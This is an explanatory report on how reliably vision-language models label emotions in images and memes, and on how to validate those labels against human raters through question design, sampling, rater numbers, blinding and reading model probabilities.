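# Emotion labels from vision-language models: how reliable they are and how to validate them against human raters

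## What an automated emotion label claims

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers have begun to use VLMs to annotate images, a job otherwise done by students and crowd workers. They give the model a picture, an instruction and usually a list of emotion words, then record the word it returns as the picture's emotion. Repeating this over a whole collection produces statements such as "a fifth of these memes express anger". How much to trust such a statement depends partly on the model and partly on what "anger" refers to, which published prompts do not always specify.

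### From picture to label

Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Affect Analysis*, used two common forms of the procedure. In one, they asked each VLM for a single emotion per image and set the sampling temperature, which controls how much the output varies, to zero. In the other, they asked how strongly the image would make an average person feel a given emotion, on a scale from 1 to 7 or 1 to 9. They collected 50 of these ratings per image at a higher temperature, about as many as there were human raters per image, and compared the averages.

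If a system exposes its word probabilities, a researcher can record those instead of a single label, for example 0.55 for anger and 0.40 for disgust. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (Shou, Meng and colleagues, 2025) defines the predicted label as the category with the highest probability, ŷ = arg max P(y | z), where z is the combined inputs and y is a category. Under that rule, a probability of 0.55 for anger produces the same label, "anger", as a probability of 0.99.

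General-purpose VLMs are attractive because they can label emotions at scale without any training examples for the task, whereas human annotation is slow and needs quality checks. In *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset*, Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) describe EMOTIC, a dataset of 34,320 people in everyday scenes. They screened crowd workers with a qualification task and hid two control images in every batch of twenty, but most of the images still got only one annotator. By contrast, in *Customizing Visual Emotion Evaluation for MLLMs*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had nine models tag 17,716 images with 751 different emotion words, and needed about 15 hours of a psychology postgraduate's time to clean up the vocabulary.

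Deng, Belongie and Christensen (2025), in *Large Vision-Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Data Annotation of Memes*, used GPT-4o because they considered it impractical to annotate more than 33,000 memes by hand. The prompt they tested included a question about emotion. They lacked suitable data to check the emotion answers against, so their only check was a preference survey on five memes.

### The menu of emotions

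The most familiar list comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman's research on faces and has six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (Ekman, 1992) treats each of these words as the name of a family of related states, and the anger family alone has more than 60 facial expressions. Ekman considered the evidence for a distinct surprise face less firm than for the others, because people in one of two preliterate cultures did not distinguish it from fear. Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Emotions* now lists seven emotions, adding contempt.

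Mikels' eight are named after the psychologist Joseph Mikels, who with colleagues in 2005 sorted photographs by the feelings they evoke. They are amusement, awe, contentment, excitement, anger, disgust, fear and sadness. The first four are pleasant, whereas the only pleasant emotions in Ekman's six are happiness and, sometimes, surprise. The same model could therefore label 60% of a set of holiday photographs as happiness using Ekman's list, but divide the same photographs into smaller shares among four pleasant emotions using Mikels'. A list can also omit a relevant emotion. The prompt that Deng and colleagues tested on memes offered fifteen words, including guilt, envy and contempt, or "None", but no word for amusement.

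Studies also define emotion categories differently. Kosti and colleagues used 26 categories and merged words that they thought nobody could tell apart in a single image. Their "anger" covers rage and resentment, and their "aversion" covers disgust, dislike and hatred. Wu and colleagues allowed several labels per image, with an average of 4.9, so the shares of images with each label add up to far more than 100%. Readers cannot compare these shares with those from a study that allowed only one label per image.

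The main alternative to categories is to rate an emotion's valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and arousal (how calm or agitated it is). These ratings keep differences of degree that a single word loses, but they blur some distinctions between kinds of emotion. Anger and fear, for instance, are both unpleasant and agitated, so agreement on valence is no evidence that a model can tell the two apart. EMOTIC adds a rating for dominance, the sense of being in control, which helps to separate them.

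### Whose emotion?

A meme might pair a stock photograph of a woman beaming at her phone with the caption "The hospital lost my test results again. What a wonderful day." The expressed emotion, which is what the depicted person appears to show, is happiness. The intended emotion, which is what the maker meant to convey, is presumably anger. The evoked emotion, which is what a viewer feels, varies. Many people would feel amusement, but someone waiting for a diagnosis might feel fear.

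Each of these labels is a defensible answer to a different question. Ekman's six basic emotions make the answers harder to tell apart, because an amused viewer has to choose "happiness". The expressed and evoked labels then match, although one describes the pose of the person in the image and the other describes the viewer's amusement. A VLM that takes the caption literally would also return "happiness", and a researcher who had not specified which emotion the label should describe could not tell whether that was an error.

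Existing studies differ, not always explicitly, on whether an emotion label describes what the people in an image feel or what the image makes a viewer feel. Kosti and colleagues asked annotators what the people in the image were feeling. They give the example of an athlete who has just lost a match and looks sad, while a fan of the winning team may be happy to see the picture. Nowicki and colleagues asked about evoked emotion, as did Wu and colleagues. Deng and colleagues tested a prompt for the "most suitable emotion word" that didn't specify whose emotion to label.

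In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts with text and images. They asked the people who wrote them which emotion they had felt during the event behind each post and which they had expressed in the post. The writers' account of what they expressed is closest to what this report calls intended emotion. The main felt and expressed emotions differed in about 10% of posts, ranging from 2% of posts expressing joy to 15% of those expressing disgust.

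The gap between authors and readers was larger. Three readers judged each of 1,440 posts, and Bagdon and colleagues compared their answers with the authors' using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels. Individual readers scored .47 and a majority vote of the three scored .48, so pooling readers hardly brought them closer to what the author meant. Readers disagreed with authors partly because they lacked background. F1 was .61 in the quarter of cases where a reader's description of the triggering event was closest to the author's, and .34 in the quarter where it was furthest off. A researcher who labels memes scraped from the web lacks that background too.

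### Do faces reveal what people feel?

For expressed emotion there is an older and more heated argument: whether a face tells an observer anything dependable about the feeling behind it.

Ekman argues that emotions evolved to deal with recurring problems of life, such as danger and loss, and that each basic emotion has a distinctive universal signal. His main evidence is that people in literate and preliterate cultures agree on which emotion certain faces show, and he also cites studies of spontaneous expressions. Ekman (1993) explains cultural differences by display rules, which are conventions about who may show which emotion to whom and when. In his view, people often mask the universal expression to follow these rules.

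In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on six emotions and concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile alone, or anger from a scowl. They argued that most experiments measure how often angry people scowl, whereas an observer or a piece of software needs the probability that a scowling person is angry. Suppose that people scowl in 20% of their angry moments and in 5% of all others, and that they are angry 10% of the time. Scowls in anger then make up 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020 of all moments, and other scowls 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, so only 31% of scowls indicate anger. The 5% is invented because most studies do not report how often an expression occurs without the emotion.

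The 20% is close to the real figure. In a meta-analysis of 47 studies that Barrett and colleagues cite, the predicted facial configuration appeared in 19% of emotional episodes on average, and the average correlation between face and emotion was .32. That is better than chance, but most episodes lacked the expected face. Smiles also depend on company. In one field study, only eight of 55 winning judo fighters produced the kind of smile that supposedly marks genuine happiness, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time.

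A criticism of emotion-perception experiments also applies to VLMs. People match faces to emotions well when an experimenter gives them a short list of words, and much less well when they must find their own. When Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania labeled faces in their own words, 65% called a scowling face angry, but they often used the same word for frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces. A prompt that lists six emotions gives the model a short list too, and if the human raters choose from the same six words, some of their agreement with the model will come from the list.

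Defenders of a link between facial expressions and feelings reply that the review attacks a caricature. Ekman never claimed that each emotion has only one face, and other researchers in the same tradition explicitly deny it. Barrett and colleagues write that they are judging only the simplified version of Ekman's theory that companies and courts use, not the theory itself. Defenders also argue that the older experiments looked for too few expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), based on 45,231 videos of people's reactions, reports 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. The number is open to challenge, since *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025) shows that different methods of analysis can produce widely different counts of emotion dimensions. Even so, such results make it hard to maintain that faces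 carry no information about feelings, a claim that Barrett and colleagues do not make.

Emotion is hard to judge from a single image without context. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), actors posed for detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories, and they portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Observers also judged the photographs differently once they had read the scenario.

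Whether Barrett and colleagues or Ekman is right, a researcher who has only images cannot check a label against what the depicted person felt. If Barrett and colleagues are right, the link between face and feeling is too loose to support a reading of one photograph. If Ekman is right, display rules can still change the expression, and the photograph does not show which rules were in force. The researcher can, however, check whether the label matches the judgments of people who look at the same image. Barrett and colleagues point out that scientists often call this kind of agreement "accuracy", which suggests a known truth where there is only consensus. The EMOTIC term "apparent emotion" is more careful. Human raters can confirm or refute the claim that viewers would describe a fifth of the people in a set of images as angry, but not the claim that a fifth of them were angry.

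The same caution applies, though less strongly, to the other meanings. Viewers can report the emotion an image evokes in them, and makers can report what they intended if asked, but these are still self-reports. Raters who judge a maker's intention are only guessing.

### Consistent, valid, and right on average

Reliability means getting the same answer again, from the same rater or from a different one. Validity means that the answer measures what the researcher says it measures. (Barrett and colleagues also use "reliability" for how regularly a facial expression accompanies an emotion.) A VLM at temperature zero will usually give the same image the same label, but this is not evidence of validity. For example, a model that labels every smiling meme "happiness" is consistent, but it gets the intended emotion of every sarcastic one wrong.

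Human raters can be consistently wrong in the same sense. In the data of Bagdon and colleagues, readers agreed with one another on joy with an F1 of .82, but matched the labels of the people who wrote the posts with an F1 of only .58. The readers' agreement is good evidence of how posts come across to readers, but considerably weaker evidence of what the writers meant to express. A model that reproduced the readers' labels exactly would match the writers' labels no better than the readers did.

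Many studies need only the proportion of a collection that belongs to each category, not the label of any particular image. A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on the other. Suppose human raters call 200 of 1,000 memes angry. Model A labels 150 of those 200 as anger and wrongly adds 50 others. It mislabels 100 memes, but its estimated share is exactly right, at 20%, because the errors cancel. Model B labels only 110 of the 200 as anger and adds none. It mislabels fewer memes, 90, but its estimated share is 11%, little more than half the true figure.

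Labelling more memes would not help model B, because its errors all go in the same direction. Sarcasm could easily produce this pattern, since a model that takes mock praise literally labels angry memes as happy and rarely makes the opposite error. Researchers can detect and correct for this bias using a random sample with human labels, but a high agreement score alone cannot rule it out.

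## Collecting the human judgments

To check a model's labels, a researcher draws a random sample of items from the collection, called the validation sample, and asks people to label them. The human judgment on each item, from one rater or several combined, is the reference label. A different question, list of answers or group of raters can produce a different reference label for the same image.

### Whose emotion the raters label

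The instructions must specify whether raters should label the expressed, evoked or intended emotion. *MultiEmo-Bench* (Chen, Furusawa and colleagues, 2026) told raters to report what they felt themselves, not what the person in the picture felt. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) asked raters which emotions the writer of a Reddit comment was expressing, which is the closest template for a study of what meme makers intend.

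The model's prompt should match the raters' question. Chen and colleagues in effect asked each rater "what do you feel?" but asked the models whether an image would make people feel a given emotion. One person's reaction is a poor test of a prediction about people in general, so the model's answers should be compared with the votes of many raters. A study with only one or two raters per image could ask them what most viewers would feel, but their answers would then be guesses about other people.

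### The answers on offer

Raters and the model should also choose from the same list of emotion labels. A short list makes answers easy to count, but it raises agreement by supplying the words. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, it did so even after a correction for guessing. The difficulty of the task also depends on the wrong options. *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)* points out that a cackling face is easy to label as amusement if the alternatives are anger, sadness and boredom. The choice is harder if the list includes excitement and contentment.

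Open answers avoid this problem but leave the researcher with hundreds of words to merge. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) combines a fixed list with open answers for videos. Annotators search a vocabulary of 130 terms, add their own if nothing fits, and mark one term as dominant. For most validation studies, open answers are more useful in a pilot than in the main study. Demszky and colleagues let pilot raters suggest missing emotions, then finalized the list and gave the main raters a definition and examples for each emotion.

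The list needs a "none" option, or raters will have to assign an emotion to images that show none. It also helps to have a separate "cannot tell" option. Demszky and colleagues told raters to choose Neutral if they were not certain that the writer was expressing any emotion, so their Neutral category, 26% of all labels, presumably contains some doubtful cases as well as unemotional ones. They did add a checkbox for comments that were especially hard to label.

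Allowing several answers suits images that evoke mixed feelings, and raters do not respond by ticking everything. Chen and colleagues collected 236,998 votes from 206,880 responses, or about 1.15 per response. However, the shares of raters choosing each emotion no longer add up to 100%. Asking raters for all the emotions that apply and then for the main one provides both the mixed feelings and a set of shares that does add up. *EEmo-Bench* (2025) has participants rank the emotions an image evokes, which takes more effort per image.

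### Yes-or-no questions and the older labels

Two of the largest datasets of evoked emotion used none of these formats. *Building a Large Scale Dataset for Image Emotion Recognition* (You, Luo and colleagues, 2016) describes a dataset collected by searching Flickr and Instagram for Mikels' eight emotion words. The researchers provisionally labelled each image with the search word that returned it. They first asked members of their own research group to choose among all eight emotions, but the members found this very hard. So they asked crowd workers to confirm the search word instead, with questions such as "Do you feel anger seeing this image?", and kept an image if at least three of five workers answered yes.

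Of 90,000 images, 23,308 passed. The workers accepted 49% of the images proposed as contentment, but only 12% of those proposed as anger and 8% of those proposed as fear. The dataset, known as FI, therefore has five times as many contentment images as fear images, and this ratio does not measure how often people post either kind.

*EmoSet* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used the same method with 810 search words, ten raters per image and a stricter threshold of more than seven yes votes. The paper's stated reason is that confirming a specific emotion is much easier than deciding which emotion an image evokes. That is true, and it probably reduces careless answers. But suppose eight of ten raters feel excitement at a picture of a mountain climber and all ten feel awe. If the search word was "excitement", the picture is labeled as excitement because the raters were asked only about that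 emotion. The label accurately records their answers, but it is misleading when a researcher gives a model all eight emotions to choose from and counts "awe" as an error.

### Relabelling the older images

Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 10,344 images from the test sets of FI and EmoSet and showed each one to 20 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers could choose any of the eight emotions or "none of the above", and they did not see the old label. The emotion with the most votes matched the old label on only 48.49% of images.

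Images that the older datasets had labelled as anger received an average of 7.2 votes for fear and 4.8 for anger. Chen and colleagues suggest that some old labels describe the emotion expressed in the image, and a furious face is more likely to frighten a viewer than to anger one. A picture of a cemetery had been labelled as sadness, but eleven raters felt contentment and five felt sadness.

The way Chen and colleagues chose the images is one reason not to conclude that half of all the older labels are bad. They asked three models whether each image could evoke its labelled emotion, then selected 5,279 images that got at least one "no" and 5,065 that got three "yes" answers. The disputed images were about a quarter of the original test sets but make up just over half of the new benchmark. If the old labels matched equally often in both groups, the match rate for the full test sets would also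 be about 48%. If nearly all the matches were among the undisputed images, it would be about 74%. The true figure is probably somewhere between, assuming that the 5,065 are typical of the undisputed images.

The new labels are also uncertain. Two or more emotions tied for first place on 9.3% of the images, and the leading emotion got more than 10 of the 20 votes on fewer than half of them. A different 20 people would sometimes have produced a different leading emotion.

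In a follow-up test, 50 new raters per image compared the old and new labels without knowing which was which. They preferred the new label in 56.57% of responses and the old one in 29.53%, and chose "both" or "neither" in the rest. This is good evidence that the new labels are better where they clearly differ from the old ones. It does not extend to close calls, because the new label had led the old by at least seven votes on all 120 test images.

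Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025) had raised the same suspicion in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*. They collected about 500 cases in which a VLM's answer differed from the dataset's label. Raters saw each image for a few seconds with both labels, without knowing which came from the model. Raters mostly chose the dataset's label when one label was positive and the other negative. They still favored it, but by a smaller margin, when the two emotions were equally pleasant or unpleasant but differed in arousal, such as sadness and anger. They chose the model's answer more often than the dataset's label only for the subtlest mismatches, such as fear in place of anger.

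Bhattacharyya and Wang found that raters preferred the model's label on average in every dataset except one of abstract paintings. This is hard to reconcile with the results by type of error unless the preference on subtle errors was strong. The raters were mainly graduate students from the research team, and the FI and EmoSet images came from a subset chosen for difficulty. The study shows that when a model's label differs from a published dataset's, the error can be in the dataset. It doesn't show how often datasets are wrong, because nobody rechecked the cases in which the model and the dataset agreed.

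### Drawing the sample

Selection also biases a validation study. If a researcher validates a model on images that look clearly emotional, the agreement score will describe those images and probably overstate agreement on the rest. A published dataset can't replace a sample from the collection itself. For example, Demszky and colleagues used a pilot model's predictions to reduce the share of common emotions before sampling, so the proportions in their data differ from those on Reddit.

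A random sample gives every item in the collection a known chance of selection. The researcher first has to decide what counts as an item. A meme reposted 500 times should count 500 times if the claim is about posts, but once if the claim is about distinct images.

Simple random sampling works well for common emotions and for overall agreement, but poorly for rare emotions. If 2% of a collection evokes disgust, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten such images, too few to estimate reliably what share of them the model labels correctly. Researchers can use the model's labels to over-sample images likely to belong to the rare category, then weight the results to correct for the over-sampling.

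Suppose that a model labels 400 of 10,000 memes as disgust. The researcher has people rate 200 of those, plus 300 of the other 9,600:

| Model label | Memes in collection | Memes rated | Raters say disgust | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 400 | 200 | 120 | 2 |
| Anything else | 9,600 | 300 | 6 | 32 |

Each row's weight is the number of memes in the collection divided by the number rated, so each rated meme in the second row stands for 32. Without weights, the share of disgust would be 126 of 500, or 25%. With them it is (120 × 2 + 6 × 32) / 10,000, or 4.3%. Unweighted counts also overstate how many disgusting memes the model finds. They give 120 of 126 (95%), but the weighted figure is 240 of 432 (56%), because each of the 6 misses in the second row represents 32 memes in the collection.

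Over-sampling too heavily is risky because the estimate then depends on a small number of misses. If the raters had found three or nine misses instead of six, which could easily happen by chance, the estimated share would have been 3.4% or 5.3%. The researcher should therefore keep a large sample of the memes that the model did not label as disgust. The researcher should also shuffle these with the memes that it did label as disgust, so that raters cannot guess the model's answer.

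### Who rates

Raters of evoked emotion should come from the group the claim is about, so a claim about how teenagers react to memes needs teenage raters. For *Chehre*, Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,242 students at one North American university, with a mean age of 20, and they state that the results describe this sample and not the wider population. Yang and colleagues accepted only people who scored above 30 on an empathy questionnaire. Such raters may be more attentive to emotion, but they may also react more strongly than ordinary viewers.

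Using experts is easier to justify for expressed emotion, because the rater is interpreting a face and training might help. *EmoNet-Face* (2025) used 13 psychology professionals and told them to follow standardised guidelines instead of relying on intuition alone. This should make labels more consistent, but the guidelines then need to be justified too, because what faces reveal is disputed. For memes, familiarity with the community that shares them may help a rater more than a psychology degree.

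### How many raters

Studies seem to disagree about whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that spending a fixed budget on fewer items with many ratings each, sometimes as many as 100, can make comparisons between models more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating every document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. The two studies used different data and different measures of success, and the second compared only one rating with two.

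For someone estimating a share, the arithmetic favours more images. Let pᵢ be the proportion of potential raters who would call image i angry. With N images and K raters per image, the variance of the estimated average is roughly

B/N + W/(NK),

where B is the variance of pᵢ between images and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the disagreement within images. Extra raters reduce only the second term. Suppose that the average is 20%, that B and W are both 0.08, and that the budget covers 3,000 judgments. Rating 3,000 images once each gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, whereas rating 150 images 20 times each gives 2.4.

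One rater per image is too few for validation, because it leaves no way to measure how well raters agree with one another. *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), a study of speech ratings, calls three raters the practical minimum for a stable estimate of Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Describing the spread of opinion on each image takes more raters. Chen and colleagues collected at least 193 ratings for each of 90 images and found that the votes of 20 randomly chosen raters correlated at 0.836 with the full set. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures polarisation among annotators, also finds only marginal gains beyond 20 raters. Many studies could sensibly use two or three raters for the whole validation sample and about 20 for a random subset.

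The total number of raters also matters. If four people label everything and one of them calls most sarcasm anger, adding images will not remove that person's influence. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows the effect in simulations. When the simulations accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

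### Training and checking raters

A pilot is the easiest way to find faults in the instructions. For *Beyond Naturalness*, all the raters labelled the same 50 samples, reviewed their disagreements together, and helped refine the guidelines before the main work began. *E³mo-Bench* added practice sessions and limited each person to 50 videos a day to reduce fatigue. For evoked emotion, training should explain the task and the meaning of the emotion words but not teach the answers, because a rater who learns the "right" reaction to a picture is no longer reporting their own.

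Screening tests have the same problem. You et al. admitted workers who matched the labels of an older art-photo dataset on at least half of 20 questions, and Yang et al. required 85% agreement with labels from FI. Both tests exclude careless workers, but also attentive ones whose feelings differ from the existing labels. They also carry labeling patterns from one dataset into the next.

Chen and colleagues checked attention with questions that have a correct answer, such as which objects are in the picture. Of 1,693 applicants, 442 qualified. During the main work, they included these checks in 40% of the tasks and removed anyone who made errors in more than 5% of their submissions. They also rejected applicants who answered "none of the above" on half or more of the trial images. That rule is reasonable for pictures chosen to be emotional, but in a collection of mostly neutral images it would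 remove honest raters and inflate every emotion's share.

### Hiding the model's answer

Showing raters the model's label and asking them to correct it can inflate their agreement with the model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers, who assigned themes to excerpts from recorded conversations. The workers' majority labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when they saw no suggestions, and 81–87% when they saw them, even when they knew the suggestions came from an AI. GPT-4's F1 score against the human labels rose from .47 to .79, although its answers had not changed.

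The reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees. It distorts how often each label is used as well as agreement, and one theme rose from 4 occurrences to 19. The suggestions also didn't save any time. The material was text, and experts might resist suggestions better than crowd workers, but emotion labeling also allows several plausible answers.

Asking raters for their own answers before showing them the model's is safer, but only if they don't see any of the model's answers until they have finished all the rating. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. After each answer, they saw the response of an AI that leaned towards "sad" and could change their own. They did so in about 33% of cases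 where the AI disagreed, compared with 4% when they worked alone. The answers they gave before seeing the AI's response also shifted towards "sad", from 49.9% of groups at the start, which was almost exactly right, to 61.4% in the last block of trials.

Model outputs also influence the human labels, less obviously, when researchers recheck only the items on which people and the model disagree. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a text-labelling project, hid model outputs until annotators had made their initial judgments, and an expert then settled the disagreements. This is a good way to find human oversights, but the expert never reviews errors that people and the model share, so the revised labels can only move towards the model. Agreement scores should use the original human answers, or the expert should also review a random set of items on which people and the model agreed.

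### Combining votes and reading disagreement

A majority vote gives each image one reference label, which is convenient for scoring a model that returns one word. But it treats an image that frightened 11 of 20 people the same as one that frightened all 20, and that difference can't be recovered if a dataset stores only the majority label. Storing every vote preserves it, and researchers can still compute the majority later.

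Images without a clear majority should stay in the validation sample, either as "no majority" or with their votes divided among the categories. *EmoVid* (2025) keeps a clip only if at least two of three annotators agree. This filter gives cleaner examples for training a model, but in a validation sample it would remove the hardest items, and the remaining ones would no longer represent the collection.

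Azari and colleagues show how much disagreement to expect among raters. They asked volunteers to act out 40 facial emojis on video, transferred the movements to synthetic faces, and had about 30 people judge each of 2,111 videos. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.305 for the label that raters thought fitted best and 0.235 for their second choice. Azari and colleagues attribute this disagreement to real variation in how people perceive faces.

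That is plausible, but the design probably contributed. The options for each video came from people's descriptions of a single emoji, so raters sometimes had to choose between similar words such as "surprised" and "amazed". Two people who see the same thing in a face can easily choose different ones. Also, the performers were students, and some of their expressions may have been unclear.

The pattern of disagreement helps distinguish poor instructions from real ambiguity. If some raters label the emotion in the pose and others the emotion in the joke on every sarcastic meme, they are probably answering different questions, and the instructions need to specify whose emotion to label. If raters confuse two categories across the whole collection, the definitions may overlap. If one person disagrees with everybody, that person is probably being careless or interpreting the task differently. In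 each case, a better guideline or an attention check should raise agreement in the next pilot.

If raters still disagree after clear instructions, and mostly about particular images, they are more likely to be reacting differently. The best test is to show the same raters some of the same images again a few weeks later. Bhattacharyya and Wang recommend publishing this kind of retest data with emotion datasets. Raters who repeat their own answers but still differ from one another have different reactions, and forcing them to agree would discard information about the image. Raters who contradict themselves are guessing or find the task unclear, and averaging over more of them will reduce the noise but won't make the question clearer.

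## Asking the model and reading its answer

Once people have labelled the validation sample, the researcher has to put the same question to the model. The researcher must choose whether to ask for one emotion or a rating of each, how to order the list of emotions, and whether to use the written answer or the probability the model assigned to it. Some of these choices barely affect the results, but others can determine whether the same model, given the same images, appears useless or about as good as a trained rater.

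### One label or a rating for each emotion

When a model has to pick one emotion from a list, choosing one rules out the others. Rating each emotion separately avoids this. Nowicki and colleagues used both formats on the same images, and the results can differ widely. In two of their photograph collections, there were 29 images for which people rated anger above every other emotion. Gemini 3 Flash, asked for a single label, chose anger for none of them. Yet its separate ratings of anger correlated with people's at 0.84 in both collections, so it could order images fairly well by how much anger they evoke.

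A single label is still the natural format for a claim about each image's main emotion, and it needs only one query per image. A researcher who uses ratings to calculate the share of images showing an emotion has to choose the lowest rating at which the emotion counts as present, and the share depends on that threshold.

### All emotions in one reply, or one per question

A model can also rate every emotion in a single reply. The *EmoNet-Face* benchmark used this format. Its main test set has 2,500 generated portraits, and four psychology professionals rated each one on 40 emotions from 0 (absent) to 7. Most of the VLMs tested agreed with these experts no better than random guessing would.

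*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this failure to the testing procedure. One of the benchmark's two prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face and told the model to leave out any it would rate 0. A model that detected only three emotions therefore had to give nonzero ratings to 22 more, which counted against it wherever the experts had given zeros. The other prompt included worked examples and did not specify a number of emotions.

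Hallmen and colleagues compared the two prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had rated the portraits with both. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. Their main results cover the five emotions the experts agreed on most (elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude). With the 25-emotion prompt, the model scored -0.001. With the other prompt, it named about five emotions per portrait and scored 0.432, close to the 0.468 between two experts.

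The required number of emotions is the likely cause, but the prompts also differed in their examples and output format. The second prompt did not help every model, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.000 with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.527 with the 25-emotion prompt, apparently because it named more emotions for some faces than for others despite the requirement.

Hallmen and colleagues then ran eleven open-weight models, which anyone can download, in two ways. In the first, each model wrote its ratings as a list and a parser (a program that extracts answers from text) collected them. In the second, each model got 40 separate questions per portrait, of the form "Does this face express X?", and wrote nothing. A VLM generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers took these probabilities at the start of the answer and calculated

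P(yes) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

Average agreement with an individual expert rose from 0.425 to 0.553, close to the 0.555 reached by the model that the benchmark's creators had trained specially for the task. All eleven models now agreed with an expert better than a second expert did.

A panel of experts is harder to beat. The average of three experts agreed with the fourth at 0.563. Scored the same way, the eleven models averaged 0.543. Only one was significantly above the panel, and six were significantly below it. The experts' agreement is also a modest standard, because two experts agreed at only 0.202 across all 40 emotions.

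### Where the gain came from

The second procedure changed both the question and the way of reading the answer. To separate the two, Hallmen and colleagues also asked for a rating from 0 to 7 on one emotion at a time, using 500 of the portraits:

| Question | What the researchers read | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All emotions in one reply | Written ratings | 0.413 |
| One emotion, 0 to 7 | Most probable digit | 0.472 |
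| One emotion, 0 to 7 | Average of the digits, weighted by probability | 0.521 |
| One emotion, yes or no | Probability of "yes" | 0.527 |
| *Two experts with each other* | *Their ratings* | *0.454* |

About half of the gain came from asking about one emotion at a time and about half from reading probabilities. Asking for yes or no instead of a digit added almost nothing.

Probabilities help because a written list leaves out near misses and clear absences alike. For one portrait, Gemma 4 12B listed ten emotions but not elation, which three of the four experts had marked as present. The model's P(yes) for elation was only 0.011, but this was higher than its value for elation on 84% of the portraits.

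To use such small differences, Hallmen and colleagues converted P(yes) to the experts' scale. They ranked the portraits by P(yes) and gave each one the rating at the same rank among the experts' ratings. For example, if 80% of the experts' ratings for elation were 0, the bottom 80% of portraits would get 0, and a portrait at the 84th percentile would get one of the lowest ratings above 0. The researchers fitted this mapping on half of the portraits and applied it to the other half, so that no portrait's own expert ratings affected its score.

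Much of the gain depends on this mapping. When the researchers instead multiplied P(yes) by 7 and rounded the result, the models scored 0.415, compared with 0.394 for unmapped written ratings. The gain shrank from 0.128 to 0.021, and only two models still scored significantly above the agreement between two experts. Getting the full gain therefore requires human ratings of similar images for every emotion. The mapping also makes the model give each rating about as often as the experts do, so the score of 0.553 is not evidence that the model would do so without it.

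A simpler result is more useful to someone who only needs to know whether an emotion is present. Hallmen and colleagues counted an emotion as present if P(yes) was above 0.5, with no mapping. The models' agreement with an expert on presence was then 0.380, compared with 0.215 for written lists and 0.388 between two experts. A written "yes" or "no" would usually give the same answer as that threshold, so this approach should also work with commercial models that don't provide probabilities. It requires one query per emotion, or six per image for Ekman's six, and it discards intensity. On the full scale from 0 to 7, the same yes-or-no answers scored 0.362, worse than the lists did on that scale.

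### Repeated sampling

Asking the model several times and averaging its answers also gives finer ratings. In the same study, the average of sixteen sampled lists scored 0.086 higher than one sampled list. But it was only level with the original written ratings, most of which used no sampling, and was still 0.129 below P(yes). If a model omits an emotion from nearly every list, averaging more lists hardly helps.

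Repeating a question about one emotion, as Nowicki and colleagues did 50 times per image, is more promising. The proportion of each answer then approximates the model's probability of giving it, although the temperature setting can distort these proportions. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At the 0.5 that Nowicki and colleagues used, a model with probabilities of 60% and 40% for two ratings will give them about 69% and 31% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this distortion.

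### When probabilities mislead

Probabilities can also be unreliable without any visible error. Three of the eleven models normally began with reasoning, so they gave almost no probability to "yes" or "no" as the first token, and P(yes) became a ratio of two tiny numbers. Hallmen and colleagues solved this by starting every answer with "Answer:". They recommend checking how much of the total probability "yes" and "no" receive. This check is necessary, but it doesn't catch every problem. Without the prefix, Gemma 3 4B still gave "yes" and "no" 96.5% of the probability, but its agreement score was 0.139 lower than with the prefix.

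The advantage of probabilities was also much smaller on real photographs. Hallmen and colleagues used 2,052 pictures of people posing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral face. They compared each model's written choice with the expression that had the highest P(yes). Using P(yes) raised accuracy by 3 percentage points on average, but lowered it for two of the eleven models. Without the neutral faces, it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 points across the ten models whose written answers the researchers could trust.

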